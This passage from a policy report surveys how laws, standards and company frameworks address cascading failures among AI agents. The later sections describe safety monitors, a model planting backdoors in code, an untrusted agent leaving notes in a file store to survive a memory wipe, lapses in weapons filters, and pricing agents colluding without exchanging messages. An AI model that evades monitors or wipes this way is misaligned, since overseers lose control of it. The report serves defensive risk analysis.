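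The page's title reflects a change in official vocabulary. Since an executive order in autumn 2026, US agencies have written "super intelligence", or SI, for what they used to call artificial intelligence. The OCC, a US bank regulator, defines it as the technologies that US law already called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term doesn't imply that a system is more intelligent than people, and an "SI agent" in recent US documents is the same thing as an AI agent.

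### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes its most detailed duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or medical devices. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

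Article 9 of the EU AI Act will require the provider, usually the company that develops the system or has it developed, to run a risk-management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, reduce them, and test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance. The article specifies no analysis method or thresholds. It uses "interaction" only for effects between the Act's own requirements, such as when a measure that improves accuracy makes the system less secure.

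Duties concerning interacting components appear elsewhere in the Act:

- **Article 15** requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. If a system keeps learning in use, the provider must also limit feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs.
- **Annex IV** requires technical documentation that explains how software components "build on or feed into each other" and how the system interacts with outside hardware, software and other AI systems.
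- **Article 25** requires a written agreement between the provider and most suppliers of components, covering the information and technical access that the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are largely exempt.
- **Article 72** requires monitoring after release, including an analysis of interaction with other AI systems where relevant.

The documentation Annex IV requires comes close to a dependency map. For the claims pipeline, it would have to show that the record passes from the extraction model to the assessor and that the reviewer can send claims back. It does not have to show whether the receiver checks what it gets, though that often determines whether an error spreads.

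The claims pipeline would probably not count as high-risk. The Act's list covers insurance only where AI assesses risk or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance, and the fictional insurer uses AI to settle small claims. The company could build its pipeline without meeting any of these duties, even if the same kind of error affected thousands of customers.

### The draft European standard

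Companies will be able to show that they comply with the AI Act by following harmonised standards, which the EU's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write at the European Commission's request. Authorities assume that a company following one of these standards meets the corresponding legal requirements (a "presumption of conformity"). According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the requested standards, on quality management.

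The standard for risk management, prEN 18228, is still a draft. The enquiry, the stage in which national standards bodies consult on the draft, began on 7 May 2026. The Greek consultation closed on 30 June, according to ELOT's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and the German one on 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). No overall result appears to have come out by early December. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management*, lists a forecast publication date of 30 March 2027.

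Objections raised in the enquiry may not affect the first edition. To save time, the standards bodies decided in October 2025 to skip the final vote on the AI standards if the enquiry result is positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that they would then deal with any comments in the next version. If someone commented in November that the draft should say more about agents passing errors to one another, the change might take years.

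CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) sets out a process for identifying hazards, estimating and reducing risks, testing, and monitoring the system in use. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not set the acceptable level. Like the Act, it defines reasonably foreseeable misuse to include misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems. A provider therefore cannot dismiss a failure just because another company's agent sent the input. The introduction adds that other standards or regulations can require specific methods for particular systems.

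Two of the draft's definitions could confuse a team that also uses STPA. The draft defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", so a model that misreads handwriting could be a hazard, but in STPA, the misreading would be a cause. The draft also counts damage to property as harm only when it can injure people or interfere with their fundamental rights. An overpayment would normally fall outside its scope, but wrongly refusing to pay for someone's medical treatment could fall within it. ISO 31000 is more relevant to the insurer's own losses.

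### What the EU means by systemic risk

In finance, systemic risk usually means the risk that one bank's failure could bring down others. The AI Act uses the term for a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must be able to spread at scale across the value chain and must have a significant effect on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or harm to health, safety, security, rights or society.

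A risk can spread across the value chain without a cascade. If a model can help people make a biological weapon, every product built on it may have the same dangerous ability, even though no product affects another. This report calls that a shared cause. Conversely, many serious cascades would not count. If an update made model M misread handwriting and hundreds of insurers overpaid on the same day, the losses could be large, but they would not come from a high-impact capability.

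The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Its provider must then assess and reduce systemic risks, evaluate the model, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. An insurer that only uses the model does not have these duties.

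Providers can follow the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply. Under Measure 3.3, signatories model each systemic risk with methods that are at least "state of the art", building on scenarios they have already developed. Jackson and colleagues point out that experts have not agreed on which methods qualify. The draft standard for high-risk systems defines the phrase as what is generally accepted as good practice, which need not include experimental research. Fault trees would probably meet that definition, and the epidemic models for agents would not.

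The Code's list of possible sources of systemic risk includes a model's access to tools and its tendency to collude with other AI systems, coordinate badly with them or come into conflict with them. Signatories must consider these sources, but they can decide how to analyse them.

The Code also gives less legal protection than a harmonised standard. European Parliament Research notes that following the Code brings no presumption of conformity, and that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models.

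### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, including risk from using its models internally. Each company must also explain how it takes account of national and international standards, but it chooses its own methods.

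The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain conduct by the model, such as helping to create a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. A rapid cascade among agents could meet this definition if it began with such conduct. A slow series of small errors across many companies would not, even if it caused more harm in total, because no single incident would be large enough. The law contains no specific provisions on mapping components.

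### Banks and insurers

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued a framework on 4 November 2026 to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI. The framework does not bind banks, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that they need not use it to assess themselves. Banks still have good reason to read it, since examiners may base their questions on it.

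The framework recommends judging a system by its possible consequences, its authority and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions, which may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. The same reasoning applies to the claims pipeline, where the payment tool moves the money but is the least intelligent component.

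Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists interdependencies among the factors a bank might use to classify a system's risk. For systems with more serious consequences, the bank might also document and test how it would detect, contain and recover from failures. These plans could cover outside agents that deal with the bank through its channels, such as a customer's personal assistant.

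The OCC also mentions "transmission channels" through which AI could affect credit, compliance, operational and other risks. It tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category, and does not require banks to add up their AI risk. This avoids duplicating existing controls, but if one model supports lending, fraud detection and payments, three departments could each record a modest risk without anyone calculating what happens when the model fails. Morrison Foerster says a bank's internal reports may include concentrations, which would help if banks choose to report them.

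The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA, 2022) is not specifically about AI, but it gives EU financial firms a more definite duty. It has applied to most banks and insurers since January 2025. Article 8 requires them to identify their information and technology assets and map the "links and interdependencies" between those assets. Firms must also keep a register of contracts with outside technology suppliers and consider whether they depend too heavily on any one supplier. The law lists possible tests, including end-to-end and scenario-based tests, but lets firms choose which are appropriate.

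If the fictional insurer were in the EU, it would therefore probably need a dependency map of its claims pipeline, even though the AI Act would not treat the pipeline as high-risk. A map drawn by the technology department might cover only servers, databases and suppliers. To help find cascades of false information, it would also have to include prompts, the decision archive, and what each agent accepts without checking.

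### Guidance written for agents

The clearest guidance on cascades comes from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025) has a separate entry for cascading failures, ASI08, which covers how a single fault, such as a hallucination, a corrupted tool or a false memory, spreads across agents and grows into wider harm. Warning signs include one agent's decision quickly triggering many others, repeated retries between agents, and a flood of identical requests. Other entries cover many of the possible causes of the original fault.

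OWASP recommends isolating agents from one another, checking outputs before they have serious effects, limiting how fast agents can act, and placing circuit breakers between planning and execution. It also suggests replaying recorded actions in an isolated copy of the system to see whether they would set off a cascade. Companies could run this test before loosening a limit or changing a policy. The recommendations are voluntary, and because OWASP's members mainly work in security, teams may need to look elsewhere for guidance on errors that arise without an attacker, such as the June overpayment, which involves no false memory, corrupted tool or hallucination.

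Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority launched in January 2026, is also voluntary. It warns that one agent's mistake can escalate quickly as others act on its output, and recommends testing agents both separately and together. It also suggests threat modelling and taint tracing, in which analysts follow untrusted data through the system to see where it could go. Few other techniques in these documents follow content along the links. An insurer could use taint tracing for honest mistakes as well as attacks, by treating every amount the extraction model produces as untrusted until an independent check confirms it.

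### Reporting incidents

Several laws require companies to report serious failures, including those that result from a long chain of events. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly" leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. DORA's definition of an incident includes "a series of linked events".

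| Rules | Who reports | What they report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Code of Practice | Signatories with the most capable models | Serious incidents involving the model | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
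| DORA | Most EU financial firms | Major technology incidents | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it |

The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73 of the AI Act, but it did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the duty in Article 73 will probably have little effect before December 2027.

The Code is the most useful of these for studying cascades, because signatories must describe the chain of events that led to the harm and analyse the root cause. That could be difficult when several companies are involved. The maker of model M might learn that an insurer overpaid its customers but have no access to the logs of the other agents involved. Regulators can also ask questions without waiting for a report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about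 safety incidents.

In the United States, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. They include limiting communication between agents to intended channels, sharing information with affected parties and notifying the government.

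Responsibility for incidents that cross company boundaries remains unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a May meeting of more than 400 people and lists clarifying the duties of developers, deployers and users as future work. NIST also plans to update its general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents.

These reports will be of limited help in estimating rare failures. California's emergency services office must publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027, but the AI-specific rules do not require companies to report how many tasks their systems completed without trouble. Ten reported incidents could come from 10,000 uses or 10 billion, a millionfold difference in risk per use. The thresholds also exclude almost everything that happens in the claims pipeline.

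### Should the rules name a method?

The best reason for leaving the choice of method open is that each method finds different problems. An FMEA might miss the June renewal, a fault tree doesn't reveal missing feedback by itself, and STPA doesn't produce probabilities. If a law required only one of these, companies would have less time and money for the others. The right method also depends on the system. An insurer can measure how often its extraction model misreads a form, while the maker of a frontier model has to consider catastrophes that have never happened.

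Another reason is that technology changes faster than law. The OCC expects to update its framework regularly, which is much easier with guidance than with legislation. US bank regulators recently narrowed their older guidance on checking models so that it no longer covers generative AI and agents. The American Banker opinion article *regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the earlier guidance suited conventional statistical models and that applying it rigidly to language models had slowed careful use of them.

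But the writer also objects that regulators removed the old guidance without replacing it. Examiners will still ask banks how they check their models, and banks won't know which answers are good enough because the OCC's new framework indicates likely questions but deliberately sets no standard for the answers. Companies may spend heavily on paperwork to protect themselves, or wait for a supervisor to object.

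Open rules also make it easier to choose a convenient analysis. The insurer's original fault tree predicts 4 wrong payments per 1,000 claims and the corrected one predicts 22, yet either would satisfy a requirement to "estimate the risk". Even honest teams can reach very different results, as the two English hospital teams did. A supervisor that receives such analyses from a hundred companies can't tell whether a low figure reflects a safer system or a less careful team.

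Requiring a particular method would solve only part of this problem, since both hospital teams used FMEA. A better rule would specify the questions every analysis must answer and the evidence it must include. It could require, for example, a map of what each component receives, a list of components that share a model or data source, and a test of the assembled system with planted errors. Companies could still choose between a fault tree and a Bayesian network. The car safety standard already works somewhat like this. It requires engineers to analyse dependent failures but leaves them some choice of technique.

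Such requirements would cost more to meet than a general duty, and the extra cost would burden small companies most. Regulators could limit them to systems that can cause serious harm or act without human approval. The requirements matter most in harmonised standards, because systems that meet those standards are presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standards cover. If the final version of prEN 18228 barely covers how errors pass between components, many providers will have little legal reason to examine this further.

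### Which documents name cascades, maps and methods

The table shows the position in December 2026. "Map" means a record of the links between components, not just a list of them.

| Document | Legal force | Cascades or interactions | Map | Analysis method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 | Voluntary | Cascading effects, in a note to a definition | Not required | None required |
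| IEC 31010 | Voluntary | Techniques for dependencies and interactions | Not required | Describes about 40, requires none |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification | No specific duty | Inventory of resources only | Organisation chooses |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Guidance | Relies on existing safety standards | Not required | None required |
| ISO car safety standard | Voluntary, but common in contracts | Names cascading and common-cause failures | Design must show elements and interfaces | Requires analysis of dependent failures; recommends types of technique |
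| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Harm to interrelated systems | Components, not links | None required |
| prEN 18228 | Draft | Misuse through interaction with other AI systems | No section devoted to one | Sets a process; no section devoted to a particular technique |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Interaction with other systems; feedback loops | Required in the technical documentation | Provider chooses |
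| Code of Practice | Voluntary | Collusion, poor coordination and conflict between AI systems | Not required | "State of the art", without naming one |
| SB 53 | Binding | No specific duty | Not required | Developer chooses and publishes |
| OCC framework | Guidance for examiners | Interdependencies and transmission channels | Not required | None required |
| DORA | Binding | Linked events and interdependencies | Required for technology assets | Firm chooses suitable tests |
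| OWASP, ASI08 | Voluntary | Names cascading failures | Not required | Suggests replay tests |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Voluntary | Errors that escalate between agents | Suggests tracing untrusted data | Suggests threat modelling and joint tests |

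## How organisations assess these risks in practice

The best public evidence comes from AI developers, which publish documents on how they assess the risks of their own models. Evidence on companies that use those models is more limited, and much of it comes from one small set of consultations and from articles by people who sell security products.

### What AI developers publish

Since 2023, several developers have published safety frameworks, which set out how they plan to evaluate, monitor and control their most capable models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many of these frameworks share a basic approach of threat modelling, red-teaming and tests for dangerous capabilities. Most concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, and they mostly don't cover ordinary mistakes that spread through a customer's software.

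Mylius found in 2025 that AI companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways to identify hazards, but described no systematic method. At the end of that year, Stelling, Murray and colleagues reached a largely similar conclusion in a more detailed comparison, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria they had adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%.

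| Part of a hazard analysis | What the twelve frameworks contained |
|---|---|
| Concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways | Only Meta and xAI published any |
| Likelihood and severity of each scenario | No company published scores |
| A way to discover new kinds of risk | No company committed to a process |
| Use of red-team findings to revise the risk model | No company committed to it |
| Measurable pass marks for safeguards against misuse | No company set any |

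NVIDIA's framework defines risk as likelihood × severity × observability, much like the risk priority number in FMEA. But Stelling and colleagues saw no connection between the formula and particular scenarios, so NVIDIA had a scoring method but no FMEA-style worksheet of scenarios to apply it to.

These results cover only what companies say in public. A company may do careful analysis that it leaves out of its framework, or may not do what it committed to there. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. The comparison also predates any changes the companies made in 2026. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) suggests that the methods are missing because it remains unclear which hazardous events developers should look for.

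### A model, its monitors and the company around it

Anthropic's 2026 reports go further than a framework by assessing particular models in use. The February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) examines the relevant models' abilities and behaviour for each threat. Another report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, counts Anthropic's internal monitoring and security measures among the safeguards, and so assesses the model together with its monitors.

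An assessment can include a monitor that nobody has fully tested. In April, Anthropic (2026) amended a risk report to make clear that its red team had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system. The insurer made a similar mistake when it relied on the reviewer agent's miss rate without checking which errors would reach the agent.

According to URIBurner's summary of the *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, the independent evaluator METR assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI used internally, company by company instead of model by model. This wider scope suits the study of cascades better, because two companies could run the same model with very different tools, permissions and monitors.

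Anthropic's August report divides the risk from misaligned models into three factors: the chance that a kind of misalignment occurs, the harm it would cause, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts this breakdown as correct but doubts that anyone can measure the factors.

Multiplying the factors also gives too low a result if they depend on a shared assumption. Anthropic's central claim is that its models are unlikely to be good at misbehaving covertly, and it acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. Here is an invented example:

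| | Chance of misalignment | Share of harm that safeguards miss | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central claim is true (95% likely) | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Central claim is false (5% likely) | 20% | 90% | 18% |

The true average of the products is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 18%, or about 1%. Averaging each column first and then multiplying would give 1.95% × 14%, or about 0.27%. Anthropic rates its factors in words such as "low", but the same dependence between factors can be hard to see in verbal ratings.

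The August report's main misalignment scenario excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes, so a cascade that began with a misread digit would not count, however far the error spread. Mowshowitz objects to this limit because most of the harm from recent failures at OpenAI was incidental, caused by models pursuing other goals.

The report lists eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model planting backdoors in code to help later models, and argues that the list is sufficient. Mowshowitz replies that ruling out eight dangers gives little assurance about a ninth, especially when the company designed its safeguards around those eight. The insurer would have the same problem if it tested its reviewer only on the kinds of error named in the review prompt.

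A systematic method can help extend such a list. Mylius applied STPA to a hypothetical AI company that lets an untrusted agent write code and wipes the agent's memory to limit what it can plan. By going through the commands one at a time, Mylius found that the agent might leave notes for itself in the company's file store, where they would survive the wipe. A test of the memory reset alone could pass without revealing this.

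Mylius's 2025 finding is therefore partly out of date. Anthropic now publishes a structured argument about named threats, but this is not a method for finding threats that nobody has named.

Anthropic's disclosures also show how long a broken safeguard can go unnoticed. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. In another case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a route to several models stayed open for weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview without the biological filters. Almost all the delay was in noticing the problem, since Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning about it.

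### Who can see, test and stop a system of agents

A developer or an insurer can examine its own agents but may not control the agents they interact with. Reid and colleagues therefore divide multi-agent systems into three tiers by how much governance the agents share. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations follow shared rules. In the third, nobody governs the whole system. The table applies the tiers to insurance.

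| Tier | Example | Who can see the dependency map | Who can test the whole | Who can stop a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | The claims pipeline | The insurer, except inside its suppliers' models | The insurer | The insurer |
| Several organisations share rules | The insurer's agents and repair garages' agents agree prices on a common platform | Each firm sees its own part; the platform operator may see the links | All the firms together, or the operator if the rules allow it | Each firm can withdraw its agents; the operator may be able to pause them all |
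| Nobody governs the whole | Customers' personal agents file claims over the open internet | Nobody | Nobody; the insurer can test only its own side | Nobody; the insurer can disconnect only its own agents |

Shared rules matter because some failures can't be seen from within a single company. Reid and colleagues describe two firms' pricing agents that match each other's $1 increases without exchanging a message. Each firm's log shows a sensible response to the market, and only someone who can see both prices will notice the pattern. The rules can require firms to share monitoring data and can set up a circuit breaker that halts the agents when prices move together.

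Reid and colleagues compare this arrangement to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries follow a common framework. Aviation has had decades to develop its framework, but companies connecting their agents today may have to negotiate theirs from scratch.

In the third tier, an organisation can restrict its agents' tools, permissions and goals. It can also let them deal only with agents that meet a voluntary standard, but this requires identity registers and reputation systems that are not yet widely available. These systems create new dependencies. For example, a fraudster could register four fake garages that vouch for one another, and an agent that relied on their reputation scores would send customers to all of them.

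A company can move to a different tier without deciding to. The insurer built its pipeline for human customers, but if a customer asks a personal agent to file a claim and answer the assessor's questions, the system then includes an agent that the insurer doesn't govern. The insurer's map would still show "customer", and its tests would still assume a person who types one reply at a time and eventually gives up.

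### What companies were doing in mid-2026

The consultations used to develop the tiers found few agent systems that companies had connected on purpose. The report lists ten people who advised on industry practice, which is enough to describe common patterns but not to estimate how widespread they are.

Companies mostly used agents in two ways. Internal agents helped with work that a person or a program could check, such as writing code or doing research, and companies relied on those checks. For customer-facing agents, which had narrow tasks such as extracting information from documents or answering questions from a handbook, companies relied on strict limits and guardrails.

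Some agents are connected by accident. Two employees' assistants may never exchange a message but still edit the same document, calendar or codebase. A company could therefore have a multi-agent system without intending to build one. An assessor who asks only about planned links will miss these accidental ones, but a search for files that more than one agent can change should find many of them.

When customer-facing systems handed work from one agent to another, they often passed on the customer's whole original request. This is safer than what happens in the claims pipeline, where only the extraction model receives the original form.

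Many companies also buy agents as a service, so they can start using them without employing anyone who could draw a dependency map or plan an injection test. Consumers can adopt a powerful agent even more easily, because they don't need approval from a risk department.

Practice may differ in other industries. OpenMined, a privacy technology non-profit, includes multi-agent decision-support tools among recent uses of AI in critical infrastructure. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) argues that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they can monitor it. Lee runs Dragos, which sells industrial security monitoring, so the opinion is informed, but Lee has a commercial interest in it.

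### When infrastructure depends on AI

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that infrastructure operators need stronger protection before their dependence on AI becomes too expensive to reverse. It contrasts a failed AI model at a bank, which may cause an unnecessary fraud alert, with one in a utility's control system, which could cut off power or water. It also compares the present to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and notes that they have struggled with cyberattacks ever since.

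The dependence runs both ways, because AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications. The model of partial outages from an earlier section shows why this matters. Suppose a fault removes 10% of a power grid's output. The grid depends on an AI service with a weight of 0.4, and the AI service depends on the grid with a weight of 0.5. The total loss *x* satisfies:

*x* = 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.5*x*

The loss is 12.5%. If the operator no longer employs people who can run the grid by hand, the first weight might rise to 0.8, which would raise the loss to 16.7%. Backup generators at the data centre would break the loop and keep the loss at 10% until their fuel ran out. These invented numbers illustrate Pendleton and colleagues' concern that replacing workers with AI leaves fewer people able to step in.

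Organisations also worry about concentration, because a handful of companies supply much of the cloud computing and AI that others depend on. A city's power, water and transport operators could each have good reasons to choose the same supplier. None would see the shared dependence on its own map of dependencies. A government agency or industry body could find it by comparing the maps, if the operators were willing to share them.

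In *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky calls for mapping and stress-testing the systems that AI runs on, and says that people have a poor understanding of how far a failure in those systems could reach.

### Testing a supplier from outside

An operator usually cannot look inside a supplier's model or data centre, but it can sometimes test whether data leaks out. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes an experiment in which Dragos placed canary tokens in two million AI prompts. A canary token is a unique piece of bait, such as a false web address, that sends an alert when someone uses it. The tokens revealed three breaches at AI providers, and cases where providers kept prompts despite a setting that should have prevented it.

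The experiment concerned stolen data rather than wrong answers, and Dragos sells security services. Still, the experiment shows that a customer can trace its own information into a supplier's systems without the supplier's help, and why a supplier's written assurance may not be enough.

The insurer could use a similar approach to check accuracy. A contract that guarantees 99.9% availability allows about nine hours of outage a year and may not cover misread forms. The insurer could send model M 100 fresh forms with known amounts each week and investigate if it misreads six or more. If an update raises the error rate from 2% to 10%, this check has a 94% chance of catching it in the first week. If the error rate is still 2%, the chance of a false alarm is under 2% each week.

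### What assessors still lack

Assessors need data on how often failures occur to rank the dangers they identify. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applied STPA and related methods to AI developers' internal use of their own models. It did not rank its findings because the operating data needed to estimate likelihood and severity are not public. A developer with its own incident history and monitoring records would have to rank them.

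Developers release some details of failures. Anthropic, for example, published the full transcript of Mythos 5's attack on real systems so that other researchers could study it. A single transcript can help researchers understand how a failure happened, but it isn't enough to estimate how common such failures are.

Suppliers have reasons to keep some information private, since a detailed description of a monitor could help an attacker evade it. A supplier could give the full details to an independent assessor and tell customers only the assessor's result. It could also tell customers when a model changes and which tests it repeated, which would reveal much less than the full details.

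Assessments also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's August report covered events only up to 15 July, and Mowshowitz remarks that a one-month delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. Companies that use outside models have the same problem. If an insurer uses four such models and each changes every two months, it faces 24 changes a year, but a team that needs three weeks to retest each change can handle only about 17. The insurer would need a short automatic test for every change and a longer one for changes to components that can move money.

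### Are ordinary methods enough?

Some of these problems look familiar. Companies have long managed imperfect people and suppliers by restricting permissions, separating the person who requests a payment from the one who approves it, keeping audit trails and checking suppliers before signing contracts. Reid and colleagues say that for some aspects of agent governance, organisations can extend these practices instead of inventing new ones. According to the Australian government's summary of their report, none of the failures it discusses is entirely new.

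The claims pipeline supports this view, since searching for the policy by accident date, rejecting duplicate payments and holding undated records are all ordinary software fixes. Reliability engineers already use circuit breakers and random delays to handle overloads. An insurer that hasn't taken these steps has little reason to start with an epidemic model of its AI agents.

But Reid and colleagues also identify familiar practices that depend on assumptions about people. A reviewer can stop one employee's series of bad decisions, but agents may make thousands before anyone looks. Unlike a hundred employees, who make different mistakes, a hundred copies of one agent can all make the same one. The threat of dismissal may deter a careless employee, but it cannot deter an agent that exists only for one task.

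Supplier management has a similar weakness. It usually focuses on whether a service is available and secure, but a model can meet both requirements and still return wrong amounts. The insurer can fix much of this by adding tests of the model's output to its ordinary checks, as with the 100 forms.

Ordinary engineering with those additions may well be enough for the insurer's own pipeline. To connect its agents to a garage's, the insurer would also need a contract that provides for joint tests, notice of updates and a way to pause the link. It will probably have no contract with the maker of a customer's personal agent, so it would have to check that agent's claims as carefully as a stranger's.
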